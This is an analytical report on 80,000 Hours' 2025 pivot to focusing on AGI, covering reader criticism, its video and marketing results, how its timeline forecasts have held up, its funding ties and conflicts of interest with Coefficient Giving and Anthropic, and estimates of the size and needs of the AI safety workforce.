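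80,000 Hours also wanted to work faster and automate more. Its headhunters built a system that reduced the staff time for a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. By the end of 2025, though, 80,000 Hours was focusing its development on searches done by people with AI's help. It had decided that a few excellent searches for top organizations were worth more than many good ones.

### What readers objected to

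Rocky, a commenter on the EA Forum, was excited about the AGI work but asked 80,000 Hours to launch it under another name. The organization's broad career service had spent 13 years building its advice, search ranking and readers' trust, and Rocky thought smaller projects couldn't replace it quickly. Rocky also doubted that the change made sense even if AGI was five years away, because the world would then need nuclear and pandemic experts to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecasts. Rocky argued that a broad adviser could help these experts without first convincing them about AI.

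A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that the existing website didn't reflect how urgent staff thought AI was, and they wanted to be honest about that. The staff member agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important, and said a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience, which could even reduce the organization's effect on AI. Honesty is a good reason to tell readers how urgent staff think AI is, but a much weaker reason to stop researching other careers. Stopping that research only makes sense if an hour of staff time does more good when spent on AI.

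Other readers worried about losing a neutral starting point for newcomers. One young organizer had moved from clinical medicine to pandemic work after browsing 80,000 Hours' long list of problems, and thought an AI-only version would probably have kept them out of effective altruism. Another reader partly persuaded the organizer by answering that the movement's institutions had favored AI for years, and that newcomers could judge the advice better now that 80,000 Hours was open about this preference.

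The head of the web program guessed that 80,000 Hours would bring at least slightly fewer people into effective altruism than it otherwise would have. It might make up some of the loss by attracting older people and people who cared about AI but had found its previous approach unappealing. The organization's strong results in the EA Survey date from 2024, before the change, so they can't show whether the guess was right.

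The organizer also complained that 80,000 Hours had neither consulted nor warned the people who relied on it, and argued that with some notice, Probably Good and similar groups could have prepared to take over. Another reader doubted that notice would have done much more than soften the shock. 80,000 Hours published the strategy after making the decision, partly, it said, so that others could assess it and adjust their own plans. It also invited people to start new career services for nuclear security and biosecurity.

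Another criticism was that 80,000 Hours had stopped asking how to do the most good and would now ask only what to do about AI. The head of the web program replied that helping AGI go well was a proxy for doing good, just as the number of career changes had been. Many questions within AI were still open, and the chief executive, Niel Bowerman, had recently spent several weeks comparing dangers such as AI-assisted coups, misaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI systems that might have feelings. The web team also wanted readers to learn to compare options by their impact, because it saw a risk that people would take any job with "AI safety" in the title.

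A reader suggested that 80,000 Hours name a level of AI investment and a benchmark score, and promise to return to a broader focus if AI fell short by 2030. The announcement had addressed the question only in general terms. It said that 80,000 Hours would need fairly strong reasons to change course, and that it planned to work out which signs would show that the strategy was failing, such as new information about AI's likely path. 80,000 Hours could easily have added the thresholds the reader suggested, but the current version of the announcement still contains none.

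This matters more as the organization grows. It had reached 50 staff by early 2026. That May, Koehler advertised eight more openings, seeking people who cared about helping advanced AI go well. People hired for that reason will probably find it harder to conclude that the organization should return to covering many causes.

### Films and advertising

80,000 Hours decided to start a video program in mid-2024, and in July 2025 it launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel hosted by Aric Floyd. The channel's first long film, at 34 minutes, is about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then improves itself very quickly. The film had nearly two million views in its first week and 5.1 million by the September review. A second film, about the incident in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", passed three million views.

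By September 2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' articles, podcasts, videos and books as in all of 2024. The first film alone would have added about 2.9 million hours, five times the 2024 total, if every viewer had watched to the end, though most presumably stopped earlier. The films are meant to cause career changes, among other things, and in September 80,000 Hours hadn't yet decided how to measure their success.

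Over two and a half years, the organization spent $4.8 million on social media ads and sponsorship of YouTube creators. Its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people, and its newsletter list doubled in two years to 562,535. In 2024 it spent about $3 million on marketing and gained about 134,000 subscribers, or roughly $22 per subscriber, though the budget probably also covered free books.

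These results had mostly met or exceeded expectations. But in the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours analyzed whom its ads were attracting and found that bringing in especially promising people cost more than it wanted. It planned to cut marketing spending to about $1 million a year and put more into content that spreads without paid promotion, starting with video. Newsletter growth then slowed and website visits fell.

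80,000 Hours had looked closely at one way of reaching a mass audience, found it disappointing, and moved to films, which it had not yet examined as carefully. Extra viewers cost almost nothing, and a half-hour film is long enough to explain an argument. But 5.1 million views, like 562,535 subscribers, could include very few people who will ever work on AI safety.

### The 2026 book

The career guide kept much of the old approach. 80,000 Hours agreed in 2024 to publish it with Penguin Random House, and went ahead after the change of strategy because the text was nearly ready and would reach new readers. The book, Benjamin Todd's *80,000 Hours*, came out in May 2026 with two new chapters on AI, which cover its effects on the job market and the case for considering it the most pressing problem.

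The book's sellers emphasized the first of these subjects. Penguin Random House wrote on its page for *80,000 Hours* that most career advice overlooks the paths "most likely to thrive in an age of AI". The Swedish bookseller Bokus, on its page for *80,000 Hours* (2026), advertised it as an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller and a guide to finding an "AI-proof career".

Publishers Weekly's review of *80,000 Hours* called the book deeply researched and its challenges to conventional wisdom convincing. It mentioned AI alongside pandemics as a problem worth working on. Its example of the danger from AI was that corporations or countries might amass unprecedented power, and it didn't mention loss of control. Todd also discussed the book in May with the podcast host Russ Roberts, in a conversation that the Hoover Institution (2026) described as covering whether to follow your passion, whether Jeff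 Bezos has lived a worthy life, and why most people won't give 10% of their income to save lives abroad.

Someone who buys the book for general career advice will therefore still find the method of comparing problems that attracted 80,000 Hours' earlier readers. This answers only part of Rocky's complaint, because a book can't keep research on other careers up to date.

### How the forecast has held up

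Expectations about when AGI would arrive swung twice in the 18 months after the announcement. Wiblin (2026) explained the first swing in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* At the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in July 2031, and a year later they expected it in November 2033.

According to Wiblin, people had been excited by reasoning models, which AI companies trained by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects like mathematics and coding. They hoped this ability would carry over to tasks that are harder to check, such as organizing an event, but it mostly didn't. Wiblin also thought that over two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. That is expensive, and the world didn't have enough chips to keep increasing thinking time at the same rate.

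80,000 Hours revised its own forecast around the same time. Its announcement referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026 and now refers to AGI within the next decade. 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period a probability above 50%.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, released by August, Wiblin called the earlier episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Programmers had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete whole projects with little help. The length of the software tasks that AI could finish with a 50% success rate was doubling every four months, compared with every seven before mid-2024. Wiblin also thought that longer thinking time had mattered less than people believed, which weakened one of the main reasons for the first swing. He still had doubts, since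 AI struggled with messy work such as running a shop.

In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated it. The drivers of progress he identified in March 2025 had kept working, as he expected, but his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued were too low.

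Todd cofounded 80,000 Hours, and the article he was scoring was its main published argument for taking AGI by 2030 seriously. He was open about his mistakes, but they all make the 2025 strategy look better, because they suggest that AI was even more urgent than he had thought. Readers can check his figures against AI's actual results. The AGI forecast is harder to score, because 80,000 Hours only called AGI by 2030 plausible, which could have been a reasonable judgment even if AGI doesn't arrive by then. So far, AI's progress has fit the organization's view of how fast it would advance much better than the views of people who accused it of believing hype.

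### From a forecast to advice

Even a correct forecast leaves a lot open about what to tell a particular person. Suppose a graduate can start safety research now or first do a four-year PhD that would double how much useful research she does each year. Only research done before AGI arrives counts, and a year of her work without the PhD is worth 1 point. If AGI arrives in five years, starting now is worth 5 points and the PhD route 2. If it arrives in 15 years, starting now is worth 15 and the PhD route 22. If *p* is the probability of the early date, then

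starting now = 5*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 10*p*

PhD first = 2*p* + 22(1 − *p*) = 22 − 20*p*

Starting now is better only if *p* is above 70%. But if the PhD would make her only 50% more productive, the threshold falls to 30%. An adviser who thinks the early date is 50% likely should therefore recommend the PhD in the first case and starting now in the second. The value of the training matters as much here as the date of AGI, but advisers have no source of forecasts for it comparable to Metaculus.

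The example leaves out 80,000 Hours' argument for starting now, which is that early work may count for more because laws and norms are still unsettled. It also assumes she has no influence yet. *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* points out that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage, so the same forecast can be a reason for the graduate to train and the official to act.

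Fast AI progress makes the problem more urgent, but it also draws in money and people who never needed a career adviser to tell them about AI, so it doesn't settle what an advice organization should specialize in either. 80,000 Hours expected its withdrawal to leave other causes more neglected. Judging the decision would require evidence that Todd's forecasts and the view counts don't provide: how many more people it moved into useful AI work, and how many never found a way into other work, or into AI itself, because of it.

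Short timelines also make career advice less valuable, since changing careers can take years. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (November 2026), Wiblin suggested seven projects for people who can't switch jobs, including telling friends and family about their worries, posting on social media and contacting elected representatives. He argued that the public could have an enormous combined effect, probably larger than that of the AI companies. He also thought the US government would have little difficulty stopping a race to superintelligence if AI risk were its top priority.

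This is political campaigning, though Wiblin linked it to careers by noting that speaking up might lead somebody else to take a full-time job. Its success depends on many people joining in and on governments responding well, and one person's letter will rarely make a noticeable difference. But writing to a legislator takes an evening, so someone who does it because of a mistaken forecast loses far less than someone who gave up a PhD for the same reason.

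## Funding, personal ties and conflicts of interest

Wiblin suggested that readers write to legislators about AI risk. His organization, 80,000 Hours, has close ties to the AI company Anthropic. 80,000 Hours gets most of its income from Coefficient Giving, whose cofounder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

A conflict of interest exists when someone's money, job or relationships could bias their judgment, whether or not they do. A doctor who takes a drug company's money may still prescribe the right drug, but the patient has good reason to want a second opinion.

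### Who pays for the advice

By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations, according to its *Our donors* page. Coefficient Giving gave more than £20 million of this. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million.

More exact figures come from comparing the grants listed by Open Philanthropy (the funder's old name) with the yearly income in 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts*.

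| Years | Income of 80,000 Hours | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | $16.1 million | $9.9 million | 62% |
| 2021–2022 | $5.9 million | $4.3 million | 72% |
| 2023–2024 | $30.5 million | $22.5 million | 74% |

The two organizations may have recorded some grants in different years, so the small rise at the end means little. Over the whole period, the funder supplied about 70% of the money. In 2023 and 2024, 80,000 Hours spent $19.4 million and received roughly $8 million from other donors. Without this funder, it would have had to find new donors, use up savings or shrink by more than half.

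Open Philanthropy once limited 80,000 Hours' dependence on it. According to its 2018 grant page, preserved as Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours — General Support (2018)*, it set the grant at the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, the amount 80,000 Hours had raised from other donors in 2017, and the amount needed to bring its bank balance to $3.75 million. The second was the smallest, so 80,000 Hours received $510,000. This rule kept Open Philanthropy from giving more than all the other donors combined. But over the whole period from 2017 to 2024, it gave more than twice as much as they did.

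All 13 grants to 80,000 Hours on Open Philanthropy's list came from its program for building the workforce on global catastrophic risks. If 80,000 Hours decided that AGI was further off than it had thought and went back to advising on global health, it would probably have to persuade a different part of the foundation to fund that work. Four of the grants, worth $10.6 million, were for marketing, so Open Philanthropy has also paid to attract much of 80,000 Hours' audience.

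Some of the smaller funders aren't very independent of Open Philanthropy. Two funds run by EA Funds gave to 80,000 Hours between 2018 and 2020. EA Funds later reported that Open Philanthropy was supplying a substantial part of both funds' budgets and all of EA Funds' operating costs. It also reported that the chairs of both funds had joined Open Philanthropy's team for growing the community.

The same money supports much of the rest of the pipeline. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. It also reported that a tight circle of donors close to effective altruism funds MATS and ARENA, another program that trains safety researchers. The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's primary funder. The funder evidently tolerates some criticism, since the article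 was about the field's insularity, but even the field's critics often depend on the same funder.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that money meant to help distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Paying for recruitment isn't wrong in itself. Medical charities, for example, pay to train doctors. The complaint is more serious when the funder also judges the results. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, and Coefficient Giving's own surveys provide some of the best evidence that 80,000 Hours works. 80,000 Hours also advertises jobs at Coefficient Giving.

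### Family, shares and former colleagues

80,000 Hours disclosed the marriage in a note to its review of jobs at AI companies. It also disclosed that Karnofsky cofounded its largest funder and that Amodei owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But it attached the note to a link to one of Karnofsky's articles, far from the passage that compares the companies, and didn't mention that he works at Anthropic himself.

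Karnofsky no longer runs Open Philanthropy. He helped lead it for years, including when it made its first grants to 80,000 Hours, and then went on leave. Open Philanthropy later announced that he had handed over to Alexander Berger, who had been co-chief executive since 2021. Karnofsky has no obvious way to order a grant today, though he presumably still knows many of the people who make them.

Some of the donors have also had a financial interest in Anthropic. When the company announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz as another investor. Tallinn has given 80,000 Hours between £100,000 and £400,000, and Moskovitz's fortune is one of the main sources of Coefficient Giving's money. The announcement doesn't show what stake either of them holds now.

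Staff also move between organizations. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a funder, for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalled that an early summary of the hypotheses his team studied at Open Philanthropy was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He showed the essay to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

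METR, which tests AI companies' models for dangerous abilities, has hired people from those companies and from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, according to Transformer. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded. By late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

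Ties like these are common in small fields. Academics, for example, marry each other and review their friends' papers. The ties matter more in AI safety because an evaluator or a government official may have to give a company unwelcome news, and the person receiving it may be a former colleague.

### The 2023 working group

In March 2023 Berger invited people from several organizations to discuss whether effective altruism should recruit less under its own name and more for particular causes such as AI safety. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed a few months earlier. *Update on cause area focus working group* lists the group's eight members: four from Open Philanthropy, two from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the philosopher William MacAskill, and Niel Bowerman, who became chief executive of 80,000 Hours the following January.

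The group met twice and then filled in an anonymous survey. Seven of the eight wanted at least some shift toward recruiting for particular causes. Seven thought Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety recruitment generously. Six agreed that much of the movement's outreach understated how much worry about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. Five thought 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on the long-term future and existential risk.

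The web director of 80,000 Hours replied that its list of problems already explained this focus, but accepted that it could be more obvious. 80,000 Hours then added explanations to its front page and career guide.

One commenter asked whether a funding body should lead the most important discussions about a movement's future. Others pointed out that nobody in the group represented animal welfare or a major organization working on present-day poverty. Several members were current or former trustees or executives of Effective Ventures, the parent organization of 80,000 Hours. The charity regulator was investigating Effective Ventures at the time.

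The group had no decision-making power, and Open Philanthropy said it was already moving toward more funding for particular causes. But Bowerman was present while his organization's main funder worked out what to fund. Two years later, 80,000 Hours made AGI its focus. It may have done so because it agreed with the funder, because it knew what the funder liked, or both. Publishing the minutes of the two meetings would not settle which.

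### A charity and a company

80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025 and became two organizations. 80,000 Hours Limited is a nonprofit company that runs the website, podcast, job board and advising. The 80,000 Hours Foundation is a registered charity that receives donations and owns the intellectual property.

In the comments on the review that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted to the EA Forum, a staff member explained why the organization uses both a charity and an entity that isn't one. Some of its work, such as advising a person who is considering a job at a for-profit company, falls outside what the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, considers clearly charitable. Operating only as a charity would have restricted that work, but donations to an organization that isn't a charity are much less tax efficient. The charity pays only for the clearly charitable work.

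This means that 80,000 Hours expected enough of this work to justify running two organizations, not that the regulator thinks advice about Anthropic jobs is harmful. The charity's legal purposes don't mention AI. The register entry *80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* lists them as advising people up to the age of 25 about careers, particularly in charities and nonprofits, educating the public about such work, and supporting research on poverty.

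The boards contain a lot of experience and few outsiders. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced these members:

| Member | Position when announced | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Lawsen | Open Philanthropy; formerly managed advising at 80,000 Hours | Company |
| Konstantin Sietzy | UK AI Security Institute | Company |
| Emma Abele | Former chief executive of METR | Company |
| Joshua Rosenberg | Forecasting Research Institute | Company |
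| Anna Weldon | Centre for Effective Altruism | Both |
| Susan Shi | Effective Ventures | Charity |
| Katie Hearsum | Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors | Charity |

Lawsen has the most direct conflict, because a director is supposed to act in the organization's interest and his employer provides most of its funding. None of the seven worked for an AI company. Any bias from their jobs would more likely favor METR and the UK institute, which 80,000 Hours recommends as alternatives to working at a company.

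The split could in principle show how much money goes to work that isn't clearly charitable. But in May 2026, the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns 80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* showed that the new charity did not yet have to file accounts.

### Anthropic's share offering

80,000 Hours says it has never accepted a donation from a corporation in exchange for promotion, though it once received $50,000 from Y Combinator to take part in a program for startups. That policy doesn't cover gifts from a company's employees, which may soon become much more important.

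Anthropic has been preparing to go public, which would let employees sell their shares. Some of them have long planned to give money away. Carlsmith, for example, said he was taking his shares partly so he could donate. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) predicted that the offering would bring billions of dollars to effective altruism. Torres is a hostile critic who calls the movement a cult, but many people inside it also expect a windfall.

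Accounts differ on how close Anthropic is to the effective altruism movement. Torres describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the first effective altruists, while eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he now denies any link.

Donations from Anthropic employees would make 80,000 Hours less dependent on Coefficient Giving, which it would probably welcome, but would also give it a financial stake in Anthropic's success. If these employees provided a third of its income and gave in proportion to their wealth, 80,000 Hours would lose about a sixth of its income if Anthropic's share price halved. Publishing an article that persuaded talented engineers to stay away from Anthropic would then be slightly bad for 80,000 Hours, and its staff could notice this without anyone making a threat.

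Sam Bankman-Fried gave 80,000 Hours between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, and his trading firm, Alameda Research, gave another £50,000 to £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours revised its career guide to put more emphasis on avoiding harm and to discuss him as a cautionary tale.

### Williams's argument and the replies

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies to stop them, and too willing to let AI take over the future. Williams wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs.

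Williams's charge about ties is harder to dismiss than the charge about values, which fits 80,000 Hours rather badly. An organization happy to hand the future to AI would be unlikely to rank loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem.

Defenders of AI safety had already spent much of the autumn answering a different accusation from some commentators, that AI companies talk about catastrophe to advertise their products or get their competitors banned. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research given higher priority. Alexander also pointed out that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies.

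*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups who oppose regulation were promoting many of these "follow the money" attacks. Johnston agreed that AI safety also has many well-funded groups, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

Alexander is right that the companies didn't invent the danger, but nothing he wrote contradicts Williams. People can be sincerely afraid of AI and still find it hard to oppose a company where their friends work. Johnston's point is also a weak reply to Williams, who wants the industry stopped, because the people Johnston describes want it left alone.

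Public statements by people connected with 80,000 Hours are a better reply. Wiblin wants Congress to question company staff under oath. Carlsmith wrote that a wiser world would forbid Anthropic from trying to build superintelligence. But saying such things is much easier than refusing to work for a company or to send it recruits. Carlsmith took the job at Anthropic, and in late 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board had more openings there than at any other frontier company.

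### Looking for signs of bias

A tie to Anthropic is evidence of bias only if the advice looks different from what an unbiased adviser would have written. The general rule is

odds of bias afterwards = odds of bias before × (chance of seeing this advice if biased ÷ chance of seeing it if unbiased)

The company review lists three troubling episodes at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. All three were public events with no close equivalent at Anthropic, so an unbiased adviser might have written the same list. If a biased adviser would have done so 80% of the time and an unbiased one 60% of the time, a reader who initially put the probability of bias at 50% should raise it to 57%.

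The review lists no concerns about Google DeepMind, in which neither Karnofsky nor Amodei has a known stake. That suggests 80,000 Hours was reacting to OpenAI's conduct rather than protecting Anthropic. Amodei's shares in OpenAI also complicate the conflict-of-interest explanation, since they would be a reason to treat OpenAI gently too.

Cases where both companies did something similar are more informative. The review twice mentions OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, but not Anthropic's. In July 2024, a month before 80,000 Hours published the rewritten review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put such clauses in some severance agreements and said it was dropping them. OpenAI's practice was much worse, because it threatened shares that people had already earned, but readers deciding between the companies would probably have wanted to know about both.

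Later updates follow the same pattern. 80,000 Hours added that OpenAI's legal struggle had continued into 2025, but it still presents Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a good example to the industry without mentioning that Anthropic later made revisions that critics say weakened it. The review does link to a podcast episode on whether the policy is good enough. These omissions are modest evidence of gentler treatment, but staff could also have neglected the page, which still describes the industry as it was in the summer of 2024.

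The timing of the grants mostly counts against the idea that 80,000 Hours changed its opinions in exchange for funding. It was recruiting for AI safety in 2015 and ranked AI first in 2016, before Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2017. In August 2024 it began advising readers to avoid most jobs at AI companies, including Anthropic, unless they trusted the leadership. Two months later it received $6.6 million, the largest grant on the list.

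Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) records that Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours $2.7 million for marketing in February 2025, a month before the announcement about AGI. The grant probably did not prompt the new strategy, although the timing looks suspicious. Open Philanthropy had been paying for marketing since 2022, and an organization of nearly 40 people is unlikely to have planned a new strategy in a few weeks.

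A funder can influence a field without changing anyone's mind, by supporting advisers who already agree with it. If Coefficient Giving does this, those advisers grow, the others stay small, and graduates mostly hear one view even if every adviser is honest. The order of the grants fits this explanation well.

To some extent, 80,000 Hours sends readers to people who think they should refuse jobs at AI companies. Its review links to arguments for a pause, and one of its eight recommended podcast episodes is with Zvi Mowshowitz, who told listeners not to help advance the frontier. Four of the other seven are with people at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The two blog posts it recommends on whether to join a company are Carlsmith's essay and "Ten people on the inside", which both describe benefits of having safety-minded people there. None of its recommendations is a full-length case for staying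 out.

### Safeguards in other professions

80,000 Hours is more open about its funding than many charities. It names most donors who have given over £25,000 and publishes its yearly income. It also discloses, on its job board page for Coefficient Giving, that Coefficient is its largest funder. The Charity Commission's *Governance 80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* lists the titles of policies on conflicts of interest, including one for trustees, but not their text.

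Other professions often go beyond voluntary disclosure where bias could do serious harm. Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommend to ordinary savers. In the United States, drug companies must report their payments to doctors, and anyone can look up a doctor by name.

These rules exist partly because clients can't easily judge the advice for themselves. A graduate choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic is in a similar position, though bad advice wastes years rather than savings. But 80,000 Hours doesn't charge its readers or earn a commission when they take a job, so the most obvious reason for regulating financial advisers doesn't apply. A strict ban on ties would also be hard to follow in a field of about a thousand people, many of whom have worked together.

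Some remedies would be easy. 80,000 Hours could move the note about Karnofsky and Amodei to the top of the company review and add Karnofsky's current job. It could publish which staff and directors own shares in AI companies, and keep those people from editing advice about their own investments. It could also add a disclosure to the job board's Anthropic page, like the one on Coefficient Giving's page, and appoint a director or two with no connection to effective altruism. Replacing a funder that supplies 70% of the money would be much harder, particularly if the most likely replacements are Anthropic's employees.

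## Who works in AI safety and who is needed

Evaluators and directors with no ties to the organizations they oversee are hard to find, partly because so few people work in AI safety. The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, put the number at about 1,100 full-time workers. Around 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy, forecasting and advocacy. The person who made that headcount had estimated about 300 technical researchers and 100 other workers for 2022.

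### How good the headcount is

The person who made the count used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, then used team pages, LinkedIn and published research to guess how many people at each one worked on safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on the list. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge thought maybe a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre did relevant work.

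Errors like these partly cancel out, but the method also consistently undercounts the field. It includes only people at organizations known for AI safety, so it misses academics who study the same problems under another name. It also left out many Chinese groups.

The field is probably larger than the staff lists of known AI safety organizations suggest. A language model sorted the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences and labeled 8.3% of those from 2026 as AI safety, up from 0.3% in 2019. The 2026 total was 999 papers, with one of the three conferences still to come, and only about 150 of them had a detectable link to a known safety organization or funder. The label includes work on jailbreaks and robustness, and researchers who do that work may not be concerned with extinction, so many of them wouldn't call themselves safety researchers.

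Counts of company staff vary even more. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) says that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Reports put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, whereas the 2025 headcount found 25. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but "safety" can also refer to very different jobs. *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) cites LinkedIn as saying that AI safety vacancies rose 91% in a year. Its examples of such jobs include a Google strategist for child and family policy.

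Nobody had published a comparable headcount for 2026 by that spring. The trends fitted to the 2025 data were 21% annual growth for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, which would give

600 × 1.21 + 500 × 1.30 = 1,376

people by September 2026. The technical growth rate is probably too low, because the calculation gave each organization its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, got 30 safety researchers in 2010.

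### Background and employers

Among the technical organizations on the 2025 list, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together had about 90 people, or 15% of the total. University groups had about 130 and the UK AI Security Institute had 50. Most of the others worked at nonprofits and startups. The companies' share is probably too low, because other estimates of their safety teams are much larger.

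Much less is known about sex, age, nationality and education. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports demographic data from about 125 alignment researchers who chose to take part. A MATS representative compared the results with the fellowship's own figures and thought the comparison suggested a large recent change in the sex ratio of people entering the field. The representative asked whether the more experienced respondents were much more likely to be men. If so, the people setting research agendas and choosing fellows would still be mostly men for some years, even with a more balanced intake.

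The best figures on universities are still the shares for Oxford, Cambridge and MIT in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, though many of its respondents didn't work on AI.

### Asking employers

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom the field needs. They most lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organizations with money to spare still turn promising beginners away. They hire people who need little supervision, and they give more weight to a recommendation from a colleague they know than to degrees, interviews or even publications.

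The shortages differed by type of work. Technical employers wanted "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and drop bad ones without constant guidance. Governance employers met technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. AI companies usually hired from their own engineering staff for jobs putting safety research into products, because the work requires years of software experience and can't be learned outside the companies.

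BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reported a similar demand for people who could lead work independently. But Conor Barnes's *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025) gave 80,000 Hours' readers a more encouraging message. He and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 leaders, several of whom said one to three years of relevant experience plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough. The reports conflict less than they seem to, because this advice excluded technical research, where Teichman found the worst shortage of experience.

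Employers' answers are biased toward the people their current projects could use, and they leave out the needs of organizations that don't exist yet. Managers also lose nothing by saying they want experienced people who need no supervision, as nearly every employer does. The answers also depend on the question. MATS wanted to know how training programs could prepare people better, so it mostly learned about shortages that training might fix.

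Nobody has properly checked the forecasts in these interviews. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS's 2024 report based on 31 interviews, divided researchers into Connectors, who start new research agendas; Iterators, who run experiments on existing ones; and Amplifiers, who manage and support the others. When a reader asked how well the report had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't expressly assessed it, though he thought the three types were still useful.

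### Counting vacancies

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyzes three years of AI safety and security vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board. Research was a main skill for 43% of the jobs, policy for 24%, software engineering for 21%, information security for 19% and management for 14%. A job could have more than one main skill. The share for operations is given as a range, 15% to 19%, because the board counted strategy jobs under operations until mid-2024.

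A vacancy exists only when somebody has agreed to pay for the job. If no funder supports a historian to study how governments have handled dangerous technologies, a count of vacancies shows no need for historians. The count also reflects the job board's own rules. Information security was a main skill for 49% of vacancies at AI companies, but 80,000 Hours was excluding most other kinds of job at OpenAI by mid-2024, so the 49% partly reflects what it is willing to list. 80,000 Hours warned in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that its choices and its improved ability to find jobs both affect the trends.

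Counting advertisements also hides how hard jobs are to fill. The number of posts standing empty at any time is

empty posts = posts advertised per month × months needed to fill each one

Suppose employers advertise 40 research jobs a year and take a month to fill each, and advertise five chief-of-staff jobs and take eight months to fill each. There are eight times as many advertisements for research jobs, but on average about 3.3 posts of each kind are empty at any moment. Zurek's data can show how many jobs are advertised but not how many are empty at a given time. Zurek also expects senior jobs to be underrepresented because employers fill many of them privately.

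### Starting from the tasks

A third method is to list what somebody must do to reduce the risk and work out how many people each task requires. Auditing is a good example, because lawmakers have begun to specify the work. A Massachusetts bill described by Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, would require annual audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Suppose it applied to six companies and each evaluation took ten people two months. The evaluations alone would need

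6 companies × 3 a year × 10 people × 2 months ÷ 12 = 30 full-time evaluators

With 20 people and three months for each evaluation, the estimate is 90. This method can reveal a need that no employer has advertised, but the result depends entirely on guesses about the work.

Who the field as a whole needs also depends on what would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who wants a treaty to stop AI development would hire diplomats and campaigners, but if AI systems are expected to do most alignment research, the priority would be engineers to check them. Before a February 2026 meeting of leaders concerned with existential risk, 58 people each chose up to three areas they thought most needed more resources. Advocacy, policy, corporate advocacy and US–China relations ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by only 15%, although it employs more than half the people in the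 2025 headcount.

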